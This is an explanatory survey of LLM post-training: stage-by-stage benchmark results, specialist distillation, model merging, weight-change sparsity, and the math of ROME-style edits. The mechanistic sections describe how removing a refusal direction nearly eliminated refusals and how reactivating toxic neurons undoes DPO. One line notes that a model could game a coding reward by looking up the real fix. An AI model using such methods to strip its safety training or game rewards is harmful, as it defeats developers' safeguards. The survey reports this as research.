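Ai2's Olmo 3 follows the Tülu 3 order, and Ai2 published the data and scores for every stage. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the reasoning version, Olmo 3 Think, used about 2.25 million examples for SFT, 200,000 preference pairs for DPO and 105,000 prompts for RLVR. The version without long reasoning, Olmo 3 Instruct, starts its own SFT from the Think SFT checkpoint, according to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), and then uses its own preference pairs and prompts.

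These scores are for the 32-billion-parameter Think model. Ai2 stopped the RLVR stage at 750 steps for the first release, then continued it to 2,300 steps and released the result as Olmo 3.1.

| Test | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR, 750 steps | After RLVR, 2,300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| LiveCodeBench v3 (programming) | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
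| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 70.5 | 74.5 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 | 93.8 |
| IFBench (following unfamiliar instructions) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 85.3 | 85.2 | 85.4 | 86.4 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |
| Safety | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 | 83.6 |

DPO improved chat and programming the most and made instruction following slightly worse. RLVR more than reversed that decline. Some of the IFEval gain is unsurprising because about 30,000 of the RLVR prompts included the kinds of constraints IFEval tests, but scores rose even more on IFBench, whose constraints were absent from training. By step 2,300 of the longer run, however, RLVR had undone all of DPO's gain in chat, returning the score to its SFT level. (AlpacaEval is a noisy test, but its standard deviation between runs is only about 1.2 points.) The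 safety score rose by almost 15 points in the longer run, which is harder to explain because the RLVR prompts covered only mathematics, programming, instruction following and general chat.

The table starts after SFT, so it doesn't show what SFT itself added. Siri's *From Base to Reasoning Model* reports this for a much smaller run, which took a small Llama 3.2 base model through the same kind of pipeline on one machine with eight GPUs. The run began with "mid-training", which is further training on selected text, here with a lot of mathematics and reasoning. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, the model's score rose from about 2% to 34% after mid-training, 36% after SFT, 37% after preference training and 72% after reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. Its IFEval score rose only from 13% to 15% in mid-training, then to 46% with SFT. In this run, SFT mainly taught the model to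 follow instructions, and most of the gain in mathematics came from mid-training and reinforcement learning.

Ai2 also tested whether Olmo 3 needed both DPO and RLVR after SFT. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 70.1 on ten tests after SFT alone, 72.7 with DPO added, 71.9 with RLVR added, and 74.1 with both. The joint gain of 4.0 points is close to the sum of the separate gains, 2.6 and 1.8, which suggests that the two stages mostly improve different things. However, each result comes from a single run.

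Another Ai2 experiment shows how much a stage's effect depends on earlier training. Ai2 built preference pairs by taking the preferred responses from Qwen3 32B and the rejected ones from Qwen3 0.6B, a far weaker model. When the researchers continued SFT on the preferred responses alone, an early 7-billion-parameter checkpoint got worse on all ten tests, and its average fell from 70.3 to 64.5. DPO on the full pairs instead raised the average to 72.9. The researchers think SFT failed because the preferred responses were weaker than the examples the model had already imitated. Such responses can still be useful in DPO, which compares them with worse ones.

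Reinforcement learning took a lot of compute, mainly because the model had to generate so much text. The 32-billion-parameter run used 20 machines to generate responses and 8 to train on them, and the training machines still spent about three quarters of their time waiting for responses.

Ai2 trained Olmo 3 on all four of its RLVR domains at once. Training only on instruction-following prompts raised the IFEval score but lowered chat quality, whereas the mixture kept both high. The mixed run received less reward in each domain than the single-domain runs but did at least as well on the tests, perhaps because the model had less opportunity to exploit any one grader. Developers with many more domains have reported trouble with mixing.

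### Training specialists and distilling them into one student

The trouble, as the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes it, is a see-saw in which improving one skill makes others worse. Xiaomi released this 309-billion-parameter model in January 2026 with a recipe that other developers soon adopted:

1. Train a general model with SFT, here on millions of examples.
2. Make specialists from it, each trained with reinforcement learning in one area, such as mathematics, search, coding or safety.
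3. Combine the specialists by multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD), with the general model as the student and each specialist as the teacher for its own area.

For MiMo-V2-Flash, Xiaomi added a second term to the usual distillation reward for each token:

Aₜ = log[π_teacher(yₜ)/π_student(yₜ)] + α A_outcome

where A_outcome is the kind of advantage GRPO calculates from a checked answer. The outcome term gives the student a way to outdo its teacher, because a correct answer earns reward even if the teacher would have reached it differently. In areas with no better specialist, a frozen copy of the student serves as its own teacher, which discourages drift.

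The student outscored its best teacher on 8 of 12 benchmarks. Its AIME 2025 score rose from 89.3 to 94.1, compared with the teacher's 93.9. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests repairs to real software, its score rose from 67.8 to 73.4, just below the teacher's 74.2. The report's claim that the method preserves the strongest teacher's performance in every domain is too strong. The student's creative writing score fell from 90.1 to 86.2. On BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches, the student improved only from 42.5 to 45.4, while its teacher scored 51.7. The BrowseComp teacher was the only one in the comparison trained with SFT instead of reinforcement learning, a difference that mattered in later work.

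DeepSeek had already trained six specialists for V3.2, but it combined them by SFT on their outputs followed by one mixed round of GRPO. For V4, in April 2026, it replaced the mixed round entirely with distillation from more than ten specialists. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives the loss as

L = Σᵢ wᵢ KL(π_student ‖ πᵢ)

where πᵢ is specialist i and wᵢ is its weight. DeepSeek calculates this over the whole vocabulary at every position, because estimates from only the sampled token were noisy and often made training unstable. With more than 100,000 possible tokens and teachers that may have trillions of parameters, storing every probability is impractical. DeepSeek instead stores the vector that enters each teacher's output layer and recomputes the probabilities when it needs them.

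NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, from June 2026, keeps a mixed RLVR stage and adds distillation after it. According to *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA added distillation because each training environment gets only a few samples per batch as the number of environments grows, which weakens its signal. NVIDIA trained more than ten teachers, distilled them into the student, trained new teachers from the improved student and distilled again. One teacher learned to ignore malicious instructions hidden in documents. For the software teacher, NVIDIA had to delete later versions of the code from the training environment so that the model could not earn its reward by looking up the real fix.

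| Test | After SFT | After RLVR | After first distillation | After second distillation | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 34.5 | 44.5 | 50.8 | 54.0 | 50.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 63.5 | 65.8 | 70.1 | 71.7 | 72.5 |
| GDPval (office work) | 23.2 | 28.9 | 46.7 | 46.7 | 49.5 |
| BrowseComp (web search) | 14.3 | 31.0 | 41.0 | 44.4 | 51.0 |
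| HLE (expert questions) | 19.7 | 25.6 | 25.9 | 26.7 | 32.1 |

Distillation closed most of the gap to the teacher on the practical tasks, and the student scored higher than the teacher on Terminal Bench. On HLE, distillation closed only 17% of the gap. NVIDIA attributes this to the reasoning teacher's additional large-scale SFT, mostly on solutions from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which taught it approaches that the student almost never produced. The teacher can only score what the student generates, so it had little opportunity to pass those approaches on.

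It can help to give the student a short "warm-up" of SFT on data like the teacher's before distillation. Distillation raised BrowseComp from 31.0 to 44.4 with the warm-up, but only to 33.0 without it. GDPval reached 46.7 with the warm-up and 35.3 without it, while HLE barely changed either way. The comparison has no score for the warm-up alone, so some of the gain may come directly from the extra SFT. Still, it fits the MiMo result, where the SFT-trained search teacher was also the hardest to learn from.

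NVIDIA and DeepSeek disagree about whether the student should match the teacher's probabilities across the whole vocabulary. In NVIDIA's preliminary tests, this never beat the simpler method of using only the sampled token, and it did worse on some agent tasks. *MOPD* (2026) may help explain the disagreement. With teachers that shared the student's origin, a version using the most probable tokens and a version using only the sampled token performed about equally well. When *MOPD* replaced the mathematics teacher with a stronger outside model, both versions became unstable, and the one using more tokens collapsed after about 18 steps. The teacher's full set of probabilities may be a detailed but poor guide when the student writes something the teacher would never write. The choice of loss may therefore matter less than keeping the teachers close to the student.

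### Pipelines that take another route

Distillation from several teachers is common but far from universal. For GLM-5, released in February 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai used a single sequence of reinforcement learning stages, first for reasoning, then for agent tasks and then for general behaviour. According to Lambert and Timbers, Z.ai also distilled across these stages, which can help the model retain what it learned earlier. For MAI-Thinking-1, from June 2026, Microsoft trained specialists in three separate reinforcement learning "climbs", combined them by SFT on the reasoning they produced, and then ran a final climb on the combined model. Lambert and Timbers consider this approach closer to R1 than to DeepSeek V4.

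The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) argues against consolidating specialists by SFT because the student never practises recovering from its own mistakes. Microsoft's final round of reinforcement learning should address at least part of that objection. Specialists also have an organisational advantage, however they are combined, because separate teams can train them at the same time.

The pattern varies across reports from the second half of 2026. Solar Open 2 distils twelve specialists into a 250-billion-parameter model. *Motif 3* (2026) describes seven specialists, and its distillation stage leaves out the outcome reward that MiMo added. According to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), the larger of NVIDIA's October models, Super, has specialist teachers, while the smaller Lightning gets only SFT and RLVR. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from November, describes only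 two experts, one for agent tasks and one for alignment.

### Merging whole models

Developers can also combine specialists by adding or averaging their weights. This takes no gradient steps, so developers already accept changes to a model's weights that an optimizer didn't produce.

It is not obvious that averaging should work. Two networks can hold the same neurons in a different order and compute exactly the same thing, yet their average would blend unrelated neurons. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, explain that starting from the same pre-trained model avoids this, because fine-tuning largely leaves each neuron in its role. It also keeps the models close together, which limits the damage. For two models with weights θ₁ and θ₂,

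loss(average of θ₁ and θ₂) ≤ average of the two losses + (C/8) ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²

where C is a limit on how sharply the loss can curve. Doubling the distance between the models quadruples the last term.

The mildest use is to average checkpoints meant for the same job. Ai2 made the final SFT checkpoint of Olmo 3 Think by taking a weighted average of two runs with different learning rates. Earlier, it had averaged two mid-training runs of the 32-billion-parameter base model. The average, or "soup", scored 69.7 on mathematics, against 66.8 and 65.4 for the original runs, and beat both on Ai2's four other groups of tests.

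Merging can also join different stages of training. *Limite 1B* (2026) describes a small model whose developers average the last five checkpoints of a distillation run before DPO. After two rounds of reinforcement learning, they run a short SFT stage on longer reasoning and merge the result with the checkpoint from before that stage. For *K2-Horizon* (2026), the developers merged separately trained reinforcement learning experts because they wanted to avoid spending time on stabilising mixed-domain training. After the merge, they used SFT to target the gaps their tests had found.

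DeepSeek presents distillation as a way to avoid the loss of performance that merging often causes. Evidence on the size of that loss is mixed. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) cites an earlier comparison in which merging recovered most of the gains of multi-teacher distillation. Developers can also combine merging and distillation. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) merged six specialists in text-and-image tasks to create a starting point for the student, then distilled the same specialists into it. The student recovered 97.0% of the specialists' average gain, compared with 79.8% for the best earlier method. The recipe also changed the choice of prompts and the weighting of the specialists, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the merge alone.

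The way a specialist was trained also affects how well it merges. Zhou, Han and colleagues (2026), in *No Task Vector Is an Island*, took reinforcement learning specialists and, for each one, trained a student by on-policy distillation with that specialist as its only teacher. Both used the same prompts, and within each model family the students all started from the same checkpoint, θ₀. The researchers then merged the task vectors:

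θ_merged = θ₀ + F(τ₁, τ₂, …), with τᵢ = θᵢ − θ₀

where F is a merging rule. The simplest rule adds the vectors. A more careful one, TIES, drops the smallest changes and resolves conflicts of sign before combining the rest.

Before merging, the distilled students were slightly worse than their teachers. For Qwen3-4B, the students averaged 56.16% over five domains and the teachers 57.23%. After a TIES merge, the students scored 56.19%, while the teachers fell to 55.38%. Across two model families and four merging rules, the merged students had the higher average in seven of eight comparisons. This may be because distillation made smaller changes to the weights, which conflicted less when merged. However, the advantages were mostly below one percentage point, and Zhou and colleagues did not establish that they were statistically significant.

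Merging a student with its own teacher sometimes gave a model better than either. In the best case, a programming student scored 37.18% and its teacher 37.51%, but their TIES merge scored 41.24%. Seven of twelve such merges beat the teacher, and the largest gain in mathematics was 0.37 points. Averaging student and teacher within each domain, then adding the results across all five domains, produced a model that scored 56.67%. This was the highest score among the single-model merges but below the average of the separate specialists. On SmolLM3-3B, the same recipe scored 33.28%, while a student distilled from several teachers had a published score of 31.24%. These two scores do not show that merging is better, because they come from different experiments with different numbers of samples per mathematics problem.

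### Do any of these pipelines include a component-level edit?

None of the pipelines described here lists a component-level edit as a post-training stage. Merging is the nearest established practice. Quantization also changes weights by a formula, rounding them to fewer bits so that the model runs faster, but it aims to leave the model's behaviour unchanged. NVIDIA's quantized Nemotron 3.5 Super kept a median of 99.62% of the original's accuracy across 36 benchmarks, with some further distillation.

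NVIDIA did rework one part of Nemotron 3.5 Lightning by hand, a small extra module that drafts several tokens ahead to speed up generation. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* reports that engineers took the module from a larger model, folded some of its matrices into others and cut it down to fit. They then froze the rest of the model and trained the module on 100 billion tokens. The direct change to the weights gave this training a starting point and came before post-training began.

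These reports don't mention edits, but that is weak evidence that developers don't use them. Companies with closed models publish much less about their training, and even a detailed report can leave out a small repair made shortly before release.

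## What does post-training change inside the weights?

If post-training changed only a few weights in a simple way, a developer might be able to skip the training run and write the change directly. Some evidence seems to point that way. After reinforcement learning, for example, most of a model's stored weights can have exactly the same values as before. But a change can be small in one sense and large in another, so it helps to keep four properties apart:

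- how many weights change (if only a few do, the change is sparse)
- how far the weights move, usually measured by the norm ‖ΔW‖, the square root of the sum of the squared changes
- the rank of the change, which is the smallest number of rank-one updates that add up to it
- how many components carry the behaviour

The number of weights a change alters, its rank, its size and the number of components it affects don't determine one another. Take a matrix with 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns, or about a million weights. Changing every weight on the diagonal alters only 0.1% of the weights, but the change has the highest possible rank, 1,024. A rank-one change can alter every weight in the matrix. Either change could be small or large. The number of altered weights also doesn't determine the number of components affected, since 1,024 altered weights could make up the whole value vector of one neuron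 or belong to 1,024 different neurons.

### How many weights change?

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan et al., 2025) compared public models before and after each training stage, counting a weight as unchanged if it moved by no more than 0.00001. SFT left 6–15% of weights unchanged, while reinforcement learning (which here includes DPO) left 68.5–96.0% unchanged. Even after more than 8,000 training steps, 86% of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's weights were unchanged.

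The exact figure depends on the threshold. A much stricter one, 0.00000001, barely affects some models but shows that almost half of one PPO model's weights had changed:

| Model | Training | Unchanged, looser threshold | Unchanged, stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | DPO | 81.4% | 76.0% |
| Tülu 3 70B | DPO | 95.2% | 87.6% |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | GRPO | 68.5% | 68.1% |
| Math-Shepherd Mistral 7B | PPO | 80.8% | 52.5% |

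The weights that reinforcement learning changes are spread throughout the network. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the updates were similarly sparse in almost every layer and every type of matrix. Only the normalisation layers, which rescale the residual stream, stayed nearly fixed.

The sparsity seems to depend mainly on whether the model wrote the training text itself. Mukherjee and colleagues found that 91% of the weights stayed the same when they applied SFT to a model's own correct answers, but only about 7% did when they applied DPO to responses unlike the model's own. Removing the KL penalty from a GRPO run made almost no difference (68.8% unchanged, against 69.8% with the penalty). These results fit the earlier finding that training on a model's own outputs keeps its behaviour closer to the starting point.

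Another experiment tested whether training the changed weights alone was enough. It ran the training once, recorded which weights had changed, then started again and trained only those. The second model did slightly better than the first, with an average of 41.9 against 40.3 for DPO, and 72.2 against 69.8 for PRIME, an on-policy reinforcement learning method. The two models also had nearly the same weights, with 94.0% matching for DPO and 90.5% for PRIME. This match is less impressive than it sounds, because weights outside the chosen set kept their starting values in both models and so matched automatically. The experiment shows that training can work without changing the other weights, but it doesn't offer a shortcut, because finding the right weights took a full training run.

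Different post-training runs may change some of the same weights. Two DPO runs that differed only in their random seed shared about 60% of their changed weights, compared with 37% expected by chance.

### Does rounding make the change look sparse?

Rounding may be a simpler explanation for all this. Most developers store weights in BF16, a 16-bit number format with only two or three significant digits, so an update smaller than about 1/256 of a weight's value disappears when the computer rounds the result. For a weight of 0.02, that threshold is about 0.00008. A typical reinforcement learning step moves a weight by about 0.000003, so it would take about 26 steps in the same direction to change the stored value.

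Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, measured how many weights change at each step of GRPO training in five models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. About 99% of weights had a non-zero gradient at each step, yet about 99% kept the same BF16 value. The optimizer keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights in which small updates can add up, but the model computes with the rounded BF16 copy. Because so few BF16 values changed, Miahi and Belilovsky sent only those to the machines that generate responses. This cut the traffic more than 100-fold and still reproduced the weights exactly.

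*RL's Razor* tests this more directly. It repeated its training with 32-bit weights throughout and got models that performed identically but had no sparsity. The gradient had therefore pushed on nearly all the weights, and rounding had hidden most of the movement, so a sparse update doesn't mean that training picked out a few important weights. The equal performance also suggests that the hidden movement mattered little.

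Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, accept that rounding exaggerates the sparsity but argue that it isn't the whole cause. Using a threshold proportional to each weight, which matches how BF16 rounds, they still found that RLVR left 36–92% of weights unchanged across public models, compared with 0.6–18.8% for SFT. Rounding affects both methods, so something else must differ between them. Step size is an obvious candidate, since reinforcement learning usually needs a lower learning rate to remain stable.

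Zhu and colleagues think the pre-trained weights also influence which weights training changes. In one middle layer of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, five RLVR runs with different data and algorithms changed many of the same weights. To test the idea, the researchers rotated the weights of certain layers in another model without changing its outputs. In those layers, the overlap with the updates from an ordinary run fell to chance. The location of the updates therefore depends on how the original weights are arranged. But rotation also changes which individual weights are small, and small weights are the easiest to alter in BF16, so rounding could produce the same result.

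### How large is the change, and which directions does it take?

SFT moves the weights much further than RLVR does. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decouple before Integration*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B separately with each method on the same dataset and compared the two task vectors. In most layers the SFT vector had a norm of 15 to 20, while the RLVR vector's norm stayed below 1. Overall, the SFT vector was about 30 times as large. Adding the two vectors in equal parts would therefore give almost the same weights as SFT alone.

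Yuan and colleagues also found that the vectors had opposite signs for 44.91% of weights, which they describe as severe interference. This seems too strong, since two unrelated vectors would have opposite signs about half the time. The figure suggests that the two methods change the weights in mostly unrelated directions, and gives little reason to think they interfere with each other.

A small change in the weights can have a large effect on behaviour. In the toy image task from *RL's Razor*, three measures of the size of the weight change explained only 34–58% of the variation in forgetting, far less than KL divergence did, so the direction of the change must matter too.

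To describe direction, Zhu and colleagues used the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one terms:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The u's are unit vectors perpendicular to one another, as are the v's, and the σ's, or singular values, are ordered from largest to smallest. The vectors in the first few terms are the matrix's principal directions, along which it has the strongest effect. RLVR left the singular values nearly unchanged and rotated the principal directions only slightly. SFT changed both considerably more, even in a comparison of two models that were about equally good at mathematics.

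Some of this follows from size alone. If θ is the angle by which the first k directions rotate, then

sin θ ≤ ‖ΔW‖₂ / (σₖ − σₖ₊₁)

where ‖ΔW‖₂ is the largest singular value of the change. A small enough update can't rotate the principal directions much, whichever way it points.

A training experiment gives better evidence that direction matters as well. Zhu and colleagues marked the half of the weights that contribute most to the principal directions and used reinforcement learning to train only those. The model learned slowly and ended up worse. When they instead trained the weights outside this half, together with the smallest weights, the model followed ordinary training closely and reached a similar accuracy, with only about 70% of the parameters being trained. In their tests, PiSSA, a version of LoRA that starts from the principal directions, did no better than ordinary LoRA and often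 collapsed at higher learning rates.

An edit that strongly changes a matrix's principal directions is therefore quite different from RLVR. It could still work, but evidence that RLVR preserves a model's other abilities wouldn't apply to it.

Post-training updates can have a far higher rank than the task needs, so their high rank does not by itself rule out simple edits. Mukherjee and colleagues found that reinforcement learning updates had on average more than 99% of the maximum possible rank, and *RL's Razor* found full-rank updates for SFT as well. But rank counts every direction in which a matrix changes, however slightly. Adding a little random noise to a rank-one update gives it full rank without noticeably changing what it does. According to Zhu and colleagues, an earlier report also found that LoRA with r = 1 can match full training in reinforcement learning.

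### Does DPO reduce toxicity through a few neurons?

To find out which components produce a behaviour, researchers have to look at what the components do, not just at weight statistics. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) did this for DPO in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, using GPT-2 medium, an older model with 24 layers of 4,096 neurons each.

"A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms" examines how DPO reduces toxicity in a language model. The researchers first trained a linear probe, a classifier that uses one direction in the residual stream to detect toxicity, and it classified 94% of comments correctly. They then looked for neurons whose value vectors point in nearly the same direction as the probe. One neuron in layer 19 promotes swear words along with "trash" and "garbage". After they trained the model with DPO on pairs of harmless and toxic continuations,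 its average toxicity score on difficult prompts fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

The weights had hardly moved. Every part of the model had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version, and the toxic neurons still had essentially the same keys and values. They were just less active. If small changes in many earlier layers together add a vector δ to the residual stream x, its match with a neuron's key k becomes

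(x + δ) · k = x · k + δ · k

If x · k was 2 and δ · k is −2.1, the match falls to −0.1 and the neuron adds almost nothing, although the neuron itself has not changed. Lee and colleagues concluded that DPO had trained the model to bypass its toxic neurons. They could undo the training by reactivating those neurons, which may help explain why safety training is so easy to get around.

*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) disputes how much of the improvement comes from these neurons. It tests this by setting only the 256 most toxic neurons in several pre-DPO models to their post-DPO activations. This produced only 2.5–24% of DPO's reduction in toxicity, depending on the model. It should have produced most of the reduction if the bypass were the main mechanism.

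Both studies found that DPO makes small changes across many layers. Lee and colleagues thought those changes worked mainly by silencing a small group of neurons, but the later study showed that most of the effect reaches the output in other ways. The later study is more convincing on this point because it measured the neurons' contribution directly, whereas Lee and colleagues had shown that the neurons' activity fell.

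Yet a single direction was enough to control much of the behaviour. When Lee and colleagues subtracted the probe's direction from the last layer while the original model was running, its toxicity score fell to 0.245, which is 85% of the reduction from DPO. The model's ability to predict ordinary text fell by about as much as it did with DPO. Subtracting the value vector of the swearing neuron achieved 60% of DPO's reduction in toxicity. The comparison may favour the probe, since the researchers had also used it to generate the toxic examples for DPO. So subtracting a direction can be an effective way to control a behaviour even when the neurons most closely aligned with that direction account for only a small part of what training did.

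### Which internal representations survive post-training?

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares base models with their post-trained versions in four respects. Its main results are for Llama 3.1 8B, with supporting tests on other models.

For factual knowledge, the researchers used pairs of statements such as "The city of Seattle is in France" and "The city of Paris is in France". They ran the model on the false statement, replaced one internal vector with the corresponding one from the true statement, and measured how far the model's answer moved from "FALSE" to "TRUE". Repeating this for every layer and token maps where the relevant information is. The maps for the base and post-trained models had correlations of 0.98 or higher. The researchers set the lower half of the scale to zero before comparing the maps, which hides some differences, but post-training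 clearly didn't move the facts to a new place.

Post-training added to the model's representations. Vectors from the base model nearly always worked in the post-trained model, but the reverse often failed.

The direction that separates true statements from false ones also persisted after post-training. Du and colleagues calculated it by subtracting the average internal vector for false statements from the average for true ones. A classifier built from the base model's direction labelled the post-trained model's vectors correctly 81–99% of the time, within four percentage points of one built from the post-trained model's own direction. Adding the base model's direction to the post-trained model's internal vectors, or subtracting it from them, changed the model's answers about as well as using the post-trained model's own direction.

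Refusal was different. The researchers calculated a refusal direction in the same way, from harmful and harmless requests, then removed it from the residual stream at every layer. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct normally refused 98% of harmful requests. Removing its own refusal direction reduced this to 1%, but removing the base model's direction only reduced it to 95%. Removing the direction calculated from a different SFT model, trained from the same base, reduced it to 36%.

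The results for that SFT model are a useful warning. It refused 99% of harmful requests, and removing its own refusal direction still left it refusing 79%. But adding the direction made it refuse every harmless request. The same direction was sufficient to cause refusal and far from necessary for it, so other parts of the model must have been able to produce refusals without it. (Each figure comes from 100 prompts, and the test counted stock phrases such as "I can't" as refusals.)

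Du and colleagues asked why post-trained models differ from base models in how confident they are. They studied entropy neurons, which are in the last layer and make the choice of next token more or less random without changing how the possible tokens rank, much as temperature does. They identified ten such neurons in each model and found mostly the same ones, with similar properties, before and after post-training. These neurons therefore don't explain the difference in confidence, and its cause remains unknown.

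This affects when a developer can design an edit. An edit that uses the truthfulness direction could plausibly be designed on a base model and still work after post-training, but one that uses the base model's refusal direction probably could not. Du and colleagues suggest that corrections to individual facts should also carry over, but they didn't test this, and knowing where a model stores a fact doesn't necessarily show where to edit it.

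### What would an edit have to reproduce?

A typical post-training update changes too many weights to write out by hand. For example, DPO changed 18.6% of the weights in Tülu 3 8B, or about 1.5 billion numbers. But an edit only has to reproduce the resulting behaviour, and many different weight changes may produce the same behaviour.

*A Bias in Disguise* (Syed, 2026) shows that changing very few weights can improve a model's score almost as much as changing hundreds of millions. Syed studied thinking loops in Qwen3.5-0.8B, which finished almost none of its MATH-500 answers within 4,096 tokens and scored 15.4%. Training only the 140 weights with the largest gradients, out of 873 million, raised the score to 39.0%, while LoRA training that changed 409 million weights raised it to 41.0%. The 140-weight change is localised fine-tuning, not a component-level edit.

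The choice of weights mattered less when Syed trained more of them. With 1,398 weights, choosing those with the largest gradients gave 42.9%, while choosing at random gave 16.3%. With 139,750 weights, choosing at random gave 43.4%, about as good as any other method. The success of an edit that large is therefore weak evidence that it targeted the right components.

Syed also found that much of the change added a nearly constant vector to the residual stream, which the original model has no dedicated weights for. In the 1,398-weight version, 64% of the weights were in four columns of the attention output matrices in the first three layers. Each column multiplies one internal value, and these four values hardly vary from token to token. If such a value is always close to μ, changing its column by Δ adds roughly μΔ to the residual stream at every token. Syed then trained only those four columns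 and replaced the resulting changes with three fixed vectors, one per layer. On 96 problems, the model with the fixed vectors scored 45.8%, compared with 42.7% for the model with the trained columns and 11.5% for the original, although it finished somewhat fewer answers than the model with the trained columns.

A constant push can work here because the model needs much the same correction on every problem, which is to finish sooner. The original model already scored 41.0% with thinking mode switched off, so the fix mostly let it use abilities it had. A constant push can't work for refusal because, as Du and colleagues found, it makes the model refuse harmless requests too. An edit for refusal has to act through components that already respond differently to harmful and harmless requests. This is one reason Sun and colleagues' method, which starts from a steering direction, then has to choose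 which heads and neurons to change. If no such components exist, the model probably has to learn the distinction through training.

Testing components one at a time may not find the right ones. When Syed applied only the part of the 1,398-weight change inside the four columns, the model finished about 60 of 500 answers. It finished about 65 with only the other part, and 342 with both. Someone who tested the parts separately could easily have concluded that neither did much to stop the loops.

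## How is a component-level edit calculated?

To change a component without training it, a developer has to decide which inputs the edit should respond to and what it should add to the output. A rank-one update settles both with a pair of vectors:

ΔW = u kᵀ

For an input h, the edited component adds (k · h) u to its usual output. Editing methods differ mainly in how they choose k and u.

### ROME: rewriting a single fact

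The best-known formula comes from research on how language models store facts. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced rank-one model editing (ROME), which can, for example, make a model place Seattle's Space Needle in Paris.

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" first looked for the layers that recall facts. The method disrupted a model's answer by adding noise to the subject's name, then restored parts of the original computation to see which ones recovered it. In GPT-2 XL, the most important parts were the middle-layer MLP blocks at the last token of the name. Restoring the outputs of several consecutive MLP blocks there raised the probability of the right answer by up to 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.6 for attention.

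ROME therefore edits one MLP block in that range. It changes the output matrix W, whose columns are the neurons' value vectors and whose input is the list of neuron activations. The formula has three ingredients:

- The key k* is the input that W typically receives when the model reads the subject's name. Meng and colleagues put 50 short random texts in front of the name and average the activations at its last token.
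- The desired value v* is an output that would make the model give the new answer. They find it by gradient descent on this one vector, with all the weights frozen. A penalty keeps the model's predictions for a neutral prompt, such as "Space Needle is a", close to what they were.
- The covariance C = KKᵀ summarises ordinary inputs. The columns of K are keys from Wikipedia text, so C records which neurons tend to be active and which are active together.

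The edit should satisfy (W + ΔW)k* = v* while changing the outputs for ordinary keys as little as possible. That means minimising ½‖ΔW K‖² subject to ΔW k* = v* − Wk*. With a vector Λ of Lagrange multipliers, one for each output, setting the derivative to zero gives

ΔW C = Λ k*ᵀ, so ΔW = Λ (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ

This has rank one, although nothing in the problem required it. Putting it back into the constraint gives Λ, and the result is

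ΔW = (v* − Wk*) (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (k*ᵀ C⁻¹ k*)

(Meng and colleagues start from a slightly different problem, in which W is the best possible memory for the old keys, and reach the same formula.)

Suppose W and C are both the 2×2 identity matrix, the key is (1, 0) and the new value is (1, 1). The original output is (1, 0), so the missing part is (0, 1). C⁻¹k* is just (1, 0), and the denominator is 1. Therefore

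ΔW = [0 0; 1 0] and W + ΔW = [1 0; 1 1]

where a semicolon separates the rows. The edited matrix turns (1, 0) into (1, 1), as required, and still turns (0, 1) into (0, 1).

The edit doesn't change the output for (0, 1) because that input is perpendicular to the key and the two neurons are uncorrelated. If they tended to fire together, so that C = [1 0.5; 0.5 1], the edit would respond to the direction (1, −0.5) instead of (1, 0). The key would still give (1, 1), but (0, 1) would now give (0, 0.5). The average squared disturbance would still fall from 1 to 0.75, because inputs with only one active neuron would be less common. ROME therefore protects ordinary text on average, but the output for any particular input can still change.

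### Many facts at once, and protected inputs

ROME's exact constraint handles one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended it to thousands with a method called MEMIT. As *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains, MEMIT replaces the constraint with a second squared error, so new facts compete with old ones. If the columns of K₁ are the new keys and R holds the missing part of each output, then

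ΔW = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

where C₀ is the covariance of ordinary keys times a constant that sets how strongly to protect them. In the 2×2 example with C₀ equal to the identity, MEMIT moves the output for (1, 0) only halfway, to (1, 0.5). It also divides the change among several layers, six of them in the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. It edits these in order and recomputes the activations after each one, because an edit to an early layer changes the inputs to later layers.

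AlphaEdit, which Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, introduced, protects chosen inputs more strictly. Let the columns of K₀ be the keys to protect, and let P be a projection that removes every direction those keys use, so that PK₀ = 0. Multiplying any update by P then leaves the protected outputs exactly as they were, since ΔW P K₀ = 0. For a first batch of edits, the formula is

ΔW = R K₁ᵀ P (K₁K₁ᵀ P + I)⁻¹

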